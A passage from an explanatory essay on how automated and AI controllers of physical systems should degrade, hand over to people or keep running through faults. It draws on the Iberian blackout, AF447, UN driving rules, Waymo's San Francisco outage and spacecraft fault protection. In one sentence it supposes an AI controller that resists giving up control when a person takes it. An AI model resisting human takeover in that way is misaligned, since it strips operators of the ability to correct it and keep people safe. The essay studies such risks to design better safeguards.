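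Load shedding fails if the shortfall in generation is too large. On 4 July 2025, part of the Czech grid was cut off from the rest with far too little generation of its own. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The relays may also disconnect less load than planned. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes a five-year international trend of shedding schemes under-delivering in major events, for reasons that include changing patterns of demand and the growth of small local generators.

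### What an AI controller can give up

An AI controller can give up more than whole tasks. It can also keep a task and do it within narrower limits:

| What it gives up | At the water works | Damage it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Stops planning filter runs but keeps dosing | Lost computing power |
| Range of set-points | Keeps the dose within a fixed band | Drift |
| Speed | Changes the dose only in small steps | An erratic sensor |
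| Area | Runs one treatment line and leaves the other to simpler control | A local sensor or network fault |
| Authority | Recommends a dose, which an operator sets | Doubt about the model, if the operator has time to check |

A device outside the model has to enforce these limits, since a damaged model may fail to enforce them itself. The PLC in the Darmstadt heating network did this by taking back control when the temperature left a permitted band.

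A limit can cause harm if the designer chose it for different conditions. Suppose the permitted coagulant dose is 20 to 40 milligrams per litre, which covers an ordinary year, but storm water needs 60. The limit would force the treatment works to underdose, even if the model had computed the right dose.

Some work in an AI-run data centre is easy to postpone. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes software agents that manage computing, networks and energy together, acting on telemetry (live measurements from the equipment) and testing their actions in a digital twin, a simulation of the site. Batch analytics tolerates delay, so an agent can postpone it when power or cooling is short. Training a large model is much harder to move because thousands of chips have to work in step.

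Stale telemetry is a more serious fault than a shortage of power, because the agent and the digital twin would both be relying on outdated information about the site. A simple safeguard is to reject any action based on readings older than a set age. Another is to freeze the last approved settings when the agent or the twin fails, so that the equipment keeps running but the agent can no longer change it. Freezing works for conditions that change slowly. Cruzes notes that AI workloads produce rapid swings in load, so a cooling setting frozen when load is low could soon be wrong.

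Designers can also structure the software so that losing its least predictable part does the least harm. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, did this for traffic signals. A language model converts plain-language emergency instructions into numerical priorities, and a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which movements get a green light. In simulations of four intersections based on traffic in Kolkata, the complete system reduced average waits, emergency waits and queues compared with fixed timings, signals that respond to detectors, and an earlier type of learned controller. Payra and colleagues also analysed what happens when the language model is lost and found the system robust to component failure.

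The traffic signals can keep changing without the language model, but operators can no longer give new instructions in words. The designer still has to choose default priorities for that case. A fallback that starts only when the model stops responding would not start if the model responded promptly with the wrong priorities, and the signals might then hold up an ambulance.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

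In the hardest recent test of load shedding, in Spain and Portugal, the relays worked but the grid still collapsed. The emergency was a voltage problem. Frequency depends on the balance of generation and demand across the whole grid, while voltage depends on the local balance of reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies more reactive power than its surroundings absorb.

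A power line supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If a line supplies 60 units and absorbs 100 at full current, it absorbs a net 40. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it supplies a net 35. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage.

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation on the day of the blackout, and only ten conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power to control the voltage, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, among other measures. But these steps also raised the voltage.

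Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when large plants cut their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, they also absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power. Protective relays then began to disconnect plants because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further. The three largest losses below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation. The shedding times come from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

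| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Relays start to disconnect pumps, 2,037 MW in all, and then customers |
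| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:22 | Frequency passes 48.0 Hz, the threshold for the sixth and last step |
| 12:33:30 | Mainland Spain has no voltage |

The shedding had some of its intended effect. The Government of Spain records that the frequency fell more slowly for about half a second around the last step, then faster again, probably because more generators disconnected. By then no shedding steps remained. Meanwhile, the voltage in places was far above the Spanish limit of 435 kV. One connection point tripped at 465 kV about 0.3 seconds after the frequency reached 48.0 Hz, and a line tripped at 485 kV less than a second later.

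These readings do not separate the effect of shedding from that of the generators that tripped in the same seconds. The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found that shedding operated correctly at transmission level and that overvoltages were widespread before and during it. The panel's briefing lists a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators among the causes. Bialek writes that disconnecting load tended to raise the voltage, because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. The Spanish government's committee concluded only that shedding may have contributed, according to Modern Power Systems. EPRI states as a general rule that shedding tends to worsen an overvoltage. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored its review, but their sponsorship does not change the physics behind that rule.

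A simulation by Albustami and Taha reproduces the mechanism on an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes. After the affected area separated, the relays shed 6.6 GW of load in half a second. Voltages at the plants rose to as much as 1.31 times normal, and the ten renewable plants still running tripped. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the simulated grid is not a model of Spain's, so it cannot show how much shedding added to the real voltage. Shedding also cannot have started the collapse, because more than 2 GW of generation had already been lost and the peninsula had fallen out of sync with the European grid before shedding began.

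### A shedding order assumes a particular emergency

The relays measured frequency and could respond only by disconnecting load. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which covers the final report, engineers had designed the defence plans mainly for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, the grid can disconnect a district without losing anything it needs, but during an overvoltage the district's load also helps to hold the voltage down. The shedding order did not take this into account.

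Shedding an AI controller's tasks in order of importance can fail when the order doesn't suit the fault. Mixed-criticality scheduling drops minor tasks because processor time is scarce. If the fault is a stuck turbidity sensor, dropping the planning task frees the processor but leaves the higher-ranked dosing task running on a false reading. A minor task may also support an important one. Without the planning task, several filters could clog and need washing at once, and washing them uses treated water from the tank that supplies the town.

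Defenders of shedding can reply that the blackout discredits only one response to one kind of emergency, and that partial operation would have worked if the plants had behaved differently. The simulation supports them. When Albustami and Taha let the renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the local voltage, no plant tripped. When they removed the plants' overvoltage relays, the area still separated from the rest of the grid but survived, with the same shedding scheme in place. Removing the relays would expose real equipment to damage, so only the first change is practical. Bialek says Spain has begun to allow it.

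The Expert Panel also wants defence plans to detect and react to rapid voltage changes, according to Power Magazine, and load-shedding schemes to recognise districts whose solar panels are exporting power, since disconnecting those districts removes generation the grid needs. It recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Spanish operators switched these by hand and had connected only about 58% of the reactors' capacity at 12:32. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. EPRI suggests that a large battery in the right place could respond to an overvoltage by charging at full power, which adds load instead of shedding it.

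Albustami and Taha also propose replacing a single fixed response with one prepared for each likely event. Their software calculates whether a switching operation or plant failure would push the voltage at any relay past its limit, and selects a fast correction in advance. In 318 simulated runs, it predicted a trip in all 77 events that disconnected further plants, and raised four false alarms. The software had complete data for the test grid, whereas the investigators in Spain had trouble getting relay settings and measurements from plant owners.

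This flexibility adds points of failure. A frequency relay needs one local measurement and no model of the grid, while a plan that first identifies the emergency needs many measurements, accurate relay settings and more software, any of which a fault or an attacker could corrupt. For some events, no fast correction would be enough, so Albustami and Taha recommend acting beforehand, for example by postponing a switching operation or reconnecting a reactor. The water works could similarly fill its tank before a forecast storm, while all four river sensors still work.

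## The case for handing control to people

A fixed plan for shedding tasks works badly in an emergency that its designers did not foresee. People can sometimes recognise such an emergency because they know things that no sensor measures. In the storm example, an operator can look at the river and see that it is brown, whatever the turbidity sensor reports.

Engineers who favour handover also argue that the people who will be held responsible should make the decisions once the controller is no longer trustworthy. If a town's water makes people ill, the courts and the public will hold the operators and their managers to account. People also do not share the controller's faults, such as corrupted weights, which can disable every copy of a model at once. They may still depend on the controller's sensors, though. An operator who sees only a stuck turbidity reading will probably choose the same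 wrong dose as the controller, so handover works best when the person has separate information, such as a laboratory sample.

Staff can restore service by hand when a control system is compromised. In December 2015, intruders attacked the conventional control systems of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, opening circuit breakers and cutting off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS Institute, 2016) describes how staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within several hours. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and enough employees knew how to use them.

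### Forms of handover

Handover is most urgent for a driver or pilot, who is already at the controls but may be attending to something else and have only seconds to respond. Control-room operators usually have minutes. They choose the set-points themselves while PLCs continue to run the inner loops. In full manual running, people also take the readings and turn the valves, so the plant relies very heavily on staff and very little on computers. Hwaseong's old method, which used laboratory tests and a reference table, was partly manual in this sense.

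Robotaxi companies use a weaker form of handover, in which remote staff advise the machine. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car's software sends remote staff a specific question and can use or reject their answer. The staff do not watch the cars continuously.

A person never takes control in this arrangement. Advice can help an undamaged car in an unfamiliar situation, but it offers little protection when the car is damaged, because the damage may be in the software that evaluates the advice. The car may also act before any advice arrives, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over.

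Bad advice can also cause a car that is working properly to make a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all of them expected their software to ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

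Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), which makes any delay in the connection matter much more. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. May Mobility and Zoox gave worst-case delays of 500 and 333 milliseconds, though for connections that carry advice, not driving commands.

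All these forms assume that the controller gives up control when a person takes it, but a controller that works against human authority might not.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

The most precise rules for handover apply to cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver may look away from the road but must remain available to take over. The car checks for signs of this, such as blinking or head movement, and must detect at least two kinds within the last 30 seconds.

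When the system detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. It switches off any film or game on the car's built-in screens and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system must intensify the warning within four seconds. It starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. The braking should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared.

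At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the normal limit. If the driver does not respond, the car travels more than half a kilometre, over about 19 seconds, between the first warning and the stop. For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, the system must make its request early enough that it can still stop the car before it gets there.

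After the stop, the system switches itself off. The car cannot move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

The ten-second waiting period is harder to justify when the controller itself is damaged, because the damaged controller keeps driving during that time. The regulation therefore allows an immediate minimal risk manoeuvre after a severe failure. The manufacturer declares which failures count as severe, and the loss of a single sensor does not count unless something else also makes the system unsafe. This is reasonable if the remaining sensors can make up for the lost one. These rules do not protect against damage the system has not detected, because the system then issues no takeover request.

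Ten seconds looks generous compared with the take-over times in most experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The mean of their 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, was 2.72 seconds. Drivers took longer when they held a phone or tablet, were doing a visual task, or received only a visual warning. They responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a take-over request in the same experiment.

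But the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so in at least one condition the typical driver would have missed the ten-second mark. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in an experiment, and many had practised, unlike a commuter who gets one request a year. Take-over time also measures only how soon a driver acts, and a driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds can still steer into a car he has not yet seen.

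The newest international rules depend less on a fixed timetable. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists at least two further rounds of amendments. One of the drafters said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with strict pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

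The new rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over and systems that do not. In the first kind, the car must check that the person is ready before transferring control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules now call a mitigated risk condition. The readiness check addresses a real weakness in handover, though it is easier for a camera to detect whether a driver's eyes are open than whether he understands the traffic.

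### Automation wears away the skill it relies on

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with handing control to people. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever could not be automated, including dealing with failures. Those are usually the hardest parts of the job, and automation takes away the daily practice that would prepare people for them, so even experienced operators can lose their skill after years of watching a machine.

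Bainbridge, drawing on earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own, distinguished loss of manual skill from loss of awareness. Process plant operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over after an alarm doesn't have that time. Designers can't rely on the operator to watch closely beforehand, because attention to a display where little happens declines within about half an hour. The automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further. At the water works, a controller could compensate for a slowly blocking dosing pump by speeding it up, and the operator might not learn of the fault until the pump was already at full speed.

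The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 had many of these features. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed it in its final report (2012). The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, leaving two co-pilots to fly the aircraft while the captain was resting.

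The aircraft was still flying normally. Holding its attitude and engine power roughly steady would have kept it safe until the probes cleared, which took about a minute at most. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

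The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The stall warning also misled them. At very low speeds, the computers rejected the data behind the warning and silenced it. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid again and the warning restarted.

This accident shows that handover can fail even when a controller detects a sensor fault and promptly hands over to trained professionals already in their seats. The crew had more than four minutes, over 20 times the waiting period in Regulation 157, but couldn't understand the situation in time. Other crews had safely handled similar losses of airspeed readings, so the accident doesn't show how often handover fails.

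### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were working properly, but too many of them needed a person's help at the same time. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer.

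Waymo set up these checks during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The times below come from the company's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

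| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own premises have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests to remote staff begin to exceed their usual number by a wide margin |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
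| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold to Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about stopped cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another stopped car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

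Some accounts of the December power outage in San Francisco exaggerate how many robotaxis stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 did, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure, 1,593, is the number of stoppages, an average of nearly two per car. State rules define a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reports the number as stoppages.

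Waymo adds that the count includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers, not only cars stopped at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more, and SFMTA at up to 64. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

The city's records leave the total effect of the driverless cars uncertain. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving them, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that busy staff left many more unrecorded. It also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the trouble caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crews are firmer evidence because the dispatch records identify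 a Waymo car in each case.

Koopman told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Waymo maintains in its filing that the cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours. If so, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. An automatic alarm on queue length could have shortened that time.

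In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests that poor sorting of the cars' requests for advice may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in order of arrival might have released a car that still had nowhere to go. Smith also questions the cars' official classification as SAE level 4, the industry's label for a system that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a car waits in a traffic lane for advice, Smith argues, level 3, which relies on a human fallback, may describe it better. A longer blackout could have brought down the mobile networks, which would have cut off the advice altogether.

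### Why the queue grew so quickly

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars send requests for help, because all seven refused to tell the senator's office. The following figures are therefore invented to illustrate how a queue of these requests behaves.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and a staff member takes one minute to answer each request. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request every two hours. That is 400 requests, or 400 minutes of work, an hour, so the company needs at least 7 people. In a blackout, each car makes ten requests an hour if nothing delays it. The work rises to 8,000 minutes an hour, which needs about 133 people.

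A company with 20 people on duty, three times its ordinary need, would soon have most of its 800 cars standing still. A car that makes ten requests an hour drives for five minutes between requests and spends one minute getting each answer. Twenty people can therefore answer 20 requests a minute, which is as many as 100 moving cars produce. Another 20 cars are getting their answers, and the remaining 680 each wait about 34 minutes.

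| Staff on duty | Cars driving | Cars getting an answer | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 680 | 34 minutes |
| 70 | 350 | 70 | 380 | 5.4 minutes |
| 133 | 665 | 133 | 2 | About 1 second |

The last row assumes that requests arrive at perfectly even intervals. Real requests come in bursts, so some cars would wait longer even with 133 people. The middle row uses Waymo's actual staffing in February 2026, when about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Even if all of them had ignored every other city and served only the hypothetical fleet, some cars would have had to wait.

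A company can also shorten the queue by running fewer cars. At ten requests an hour, 20 people can support 120 cars. This supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early, but the suspended cars still have to get off the road. Cars that cross dark junctions on the way to a depot produce more requests, and cars that pull over nearby need free spaces.

Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of requests. It has added an internal alert for sudden increases, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. Wang quotes a Waymo manager who told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals in such an outage. When its remote staff were overloaded, the company responded partly by removing the human decision. That is sensible for cars that are working properly and can cross safely, but a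 car with a failing camera would lose a useful check unless the software kept the request for cars with known faults.

At the same hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had improved how it trains hotline staff and ranks urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

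California has since required companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. Good training makes each answer better and perhaps faster, but it could not have closed the gap between 20 people and 133.

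### Making the human fallback real

Defenders of handover can reply that these cases are evidence only against neglected fallbacks, and that people can take over if they have been prepared. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a human fallback counts only if the operator keeps it staffed, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to maintain that ability. A firm that has closed down the manual process, or let it decay, has no human fallback, even if its documents list one.

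Shelby wrote for British financial firms, such as a bank that might switch from an AI assistant back to a call centre. The same conditions apply to physical plant, but with a deadline. A bank can apologise for a delay and compensate its customers, while a water works has to act before the delay causes harm. The fallback to human control also has to keep working during the event that triggers it. In San Francisco, the blackout reached Waymo's own premises.

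Suppose the AI controller at the water works fails at night, when nobody is on site. The operator on call needs 95 minutes to respond: 5 to notice the alarm, 40 to drive in, 20 to understand the situation, and 30 to test the water and set a new dose. If underdosed water passes the filters after an hour, the new dose comes too late. If the alarm also closes the intake and the tank holds four hours of supply, the handover works, but only because the automatic stop gives the operator enough time.

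A fair test would measure those times without warning the staff. During an ordinary night shift, a supervisor could isolate one treatment line, send its water to waste, and feed its controller a frozen turbidity reading. The supervisor would record how long the crew took to notice, take control and reach a correct dose, and compare the total with a limit set beforehand. A second test could cut off the controller entirely, so that the crew had to use the laboratory and the reference table.

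For a robotaxi fleet, testers could send simulated requests to the staff on an ordinary shift at 20 times the usual rate and time the slowest answers. SFMTA has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans and test them with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. Tabletop exercises can reveal a missing phone number or a misunderstood instruction, but they will not reveal a queue unless someone also calculates whether staff can keep up with the requests.

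Frequent practice also slows the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Both cost money, and manual periods give up some of the efficiency the owner bought the AI to gain. The cost is hardest to justify at the most reliable plants, where staff may go years without needing the skill, but staff there also get the least practice from real failures.

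Even a good record of drills is only modest evidence that crews are reliable. If five crews each complete one unannounced drill a month for a year and all 60 drills succeed, their true failure rate could still be almost 5%. That is nearly six times the failure probability of the single shutdown channel tested once a year, and some real emergencies will be harder than the drills, so the water works would still need the relay that closes the intake.

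## The case for keeping full service through redundancy

Stopping a physical system or handing it to people can leave it without full control for a time, and some systems cannot tolerate that. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A grid's frequency can fall dangerously low within seconds, so the controllers that hold it steady cannot pause while someone looks for a fault. A spacecraft that has to brake into orbit flies past the planet if its engine does not fire in time.

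Engineers who favour redundancy argue that such plants need fail-operational systems, which keep functioning after a fault. They install more sensors, computers or actuators than the job needs, so that the rest can carry on when one fails. At the water works, spare river sensors could have kept the dose correct during the storm without closing the intake or waking anyone, if the storm had not disabled them too.

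### How spare channels take over

The simplest arrangement is a hot standby, a second computer that runs alongside the main one and is ready to take over immediately. It usually takes over when the main computer stops sending its heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is running. This works if the main computer stops completely, but not if a fault makes it compute the wrong dose, because it can still send its heartbeat.

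Engineers compare channels to catch wrong outputs. Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch point out in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems* that two parallel channels can reveal a fault but cannot show which of them has it. If one computes a dose of 30 milligrams per litre and the other 60, the comparison shows only that something is wrong. A third channel that computes 31 indicates that the second is faulty, at least if faults are independent.

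| Arrangement | After one wrong output | After a wrong output in another channel |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer and hot standby with a heartbeat | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Two channels that compare results | Both stop, or a person decides | Already stopped |
| Three channels that vote | The other two carry on | The last two disagree and stop |
| Two pairs, each comparing its own results | The affected pair withdraws and the other carries on | The second pair stops if the fault is there |

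*Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) describes the last arrangement for cars. The car still drives after the first fault, but it is then only fail-safe, because another fault would stop it.

Spare channels also add parts that can fail. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the rate that Julitz and colleagues used, and nobody repairs it. The probability that a single computer still works after t hours is R = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The probability that at least two of three still work is 3R² − 2R³. After 1,000 hours, the single computer has a 9.5% chance of having failed, and the three-computer system has a 2.5% chance. But the three-computer system is more reliable only while R is above one half, which lasts about 6,900 hours, or nine and a half months of continuous running.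 With four computers, of which two must work, the advantage lasts about 14,600 hours. Triplication therefore gives the operator time to repair the first failure, but the benefit gradually disappears if the failed computer is left in place.

The switch to a backup can also fail. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from the laboratory that runs many of NASA's planetary missions, reports numerous cases in which supposedly redundant systems did not switch over when the main path failed.

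Aircraft makers have the longest experience with computers that must not stop. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces. Brière and Traverse (1993) describe how each flight-control computer on the Airbus A320 has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them. If the two disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Airbus also used two types of computer, with different processors and software, so that one design error would be unlikely to disable them all. Yeh (1996) reports that the Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three different processors. If too many sensors or computers fail, these aircraft switch to simpler control rules with fewer protections, so they are fail-operational for the first faults and fail-degraded for later ones.

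Airlines' experience applies only partly to AI controllers. Separate teams can write flight software to the same specification, and engineers can check each version against it. But there is no complete specification of the right dose for every kind of river water, which is partly why the works uses a learned dosing model.

### Why three units may be too few to agree

Voting is simple when one trusted device receives every channel's output. But that device is a single point of failure, so designers may have each unit vote on the messages it receives from the others. A faulty unit can then send different messages to different receivers. An attacker could cause this, but so could a weak transmitter whose voltage one receiver reads as 1 and another as 0.

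*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that a system of this kind needs at least 3f + 1 units to survive f faulty ones. To survive them, all the sound units must settle on the same command, and if the unit issuing the command is sound, they must settle on the command it sent.

Three units cannot meet both conditions if one of them is faulty. Suppose unit A sends a command to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "open" from A, but C reports that A sent "close". If C is faulty, A sent "open" to both, and B must open. If A is faulty, it sent "open" to B and "close" to C. B receives the same messages in either case, so it must open in both. By the same reasoning, C must follow the "close" it received directly. When A is faulty, B therefore opens and C closes, although both are sound.

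A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on what A sent them and take the majority of the three values. If A is faulty and sends "open", "open" and "close", all three units see the same values and choose "open". If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct copies of the command and one false one, so they still follow the command. In larger systems, f faulty units among 3f can behave like one faulty unit among three, so 3f units are not enough. Surviving two faulty units takes seven units in total, and surviving three takes ten.

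Digital signatures reduce the number of units needed. If C cannot forge A's signature, it cannot misreport A's command, and three units can tolerate one faulty unit. An attacker who steals A's key removes that protection.

Byzantine agreement ensures that working units act together, but not that they are right. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that its guarantees do not show whether the units base their judgements on the same evidence. For example, if four dosing controllers all read the same frozen turbidity sensor, they will agree on the wrong dose.

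### When a spacecraft must not stop

Engineers design spacecraft to stop work or carry on after a fault, depending on what the craft is doing. JPL's guide requires the craft to respond to a fault by entering a safe state that it can hold for at least two weeks. In this safe mode, the craft cancels its stored commands, switches off equipment it does not need and keeps a radio link to Earth. Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025 while flying past Jupiter, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025). During a critical event such as entering orbit, completing the event takes priority over the craft's safety.

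New Horizons, the first mission to Pluto, carried two command computers, two guidance processors, two star trackers and two data recorders. On 4 July 2015, its main computer was compressing old data while storing the commands for the flyby, and it could not do both at once. *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) recounts that the fault software stopped receiving the main computer's heartbeat signal, switched to the backup and put the craft into safe mode. Mission controllers had no contact with it for 77 minutes.

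NASA found a timing flaw in the commands but no hardware or software fault. Recovery lasted until 7 July because a signal took about nine hours to reach the craft and return. The mission lost almost three days of observations, but none were in its highest-priority group.

The redundancy worked partly because the two computers were doing different things. The backup had stored its copy of the flyby commands a day earlier and was not compressing data. If both had been running the same commands at the same time, both would probably have stalled.

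On 7 July, New Horizons entered an encounter state. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that a fault during cruise would have suspended the command sequence, but in this state the software would continue it and save as many observations as it could. The team started the sequence seven days before the closest approach to leave time to recover from a late failure. They expected recovery from an unfamiliar fault to take about four days, and most of the essential observations began three days before the closest approach. Both computers held the commands, and the team planned each essential observation more than once, so that no single fault would lose it. The flyby on 14 July succeeded.

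Continuing to operate through a fault does not always require spare hardware. NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE had few duplicate parts, yet the team disabled most of its automatic fault responses before it braked into orbit in 2013, as Cannon, Berg and colleagues describe in *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*. A five-minute delay in the burn would still have left enough fuel for most of the science, but a delay of more than 20 minutes would have made the mission useless. The software would normally have abandoned the burn if the craft pointed more than 10 degrees off course. The team raised that limit to 180 degrees, which in effect removed it. Controllers would restart the burn only if at least four of five measurements indicated that it had failed, because acting on one bad sensor could have interrupted a good burn. Nothing went wrong, so a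 real fault never tested these plans.

These missions show that a plant can have a safe state at some times and not at others. For the water works, this depends on the level in its tank. A designer could define a critical period, such as a large fire while the tank is low, in which the works keeps treating water despite faults that would normally stop it. Running through faults also lets a damaged controller keep operating, so the period needs a fixed end and a list of the faults that still stop the plant. New Horizons' encounter sequence lasted nine days, and the team had rehearsed parts of it in flight in 2012 and 2013.

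### Failures that redundancy shares

Air France flight 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice blocked at least two of them at nearly the same time. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent units. Such failures are the main objection to redundancy, because each extra probe of the same design is likely to freeze in the same cloud.

Engineers estimate its effect with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that hit every channel at once. For the two-out-of-three shutdown system described earlier, with a dangerous failure rate λ and a test interval T, the average probability of failure on demand becomes approximately

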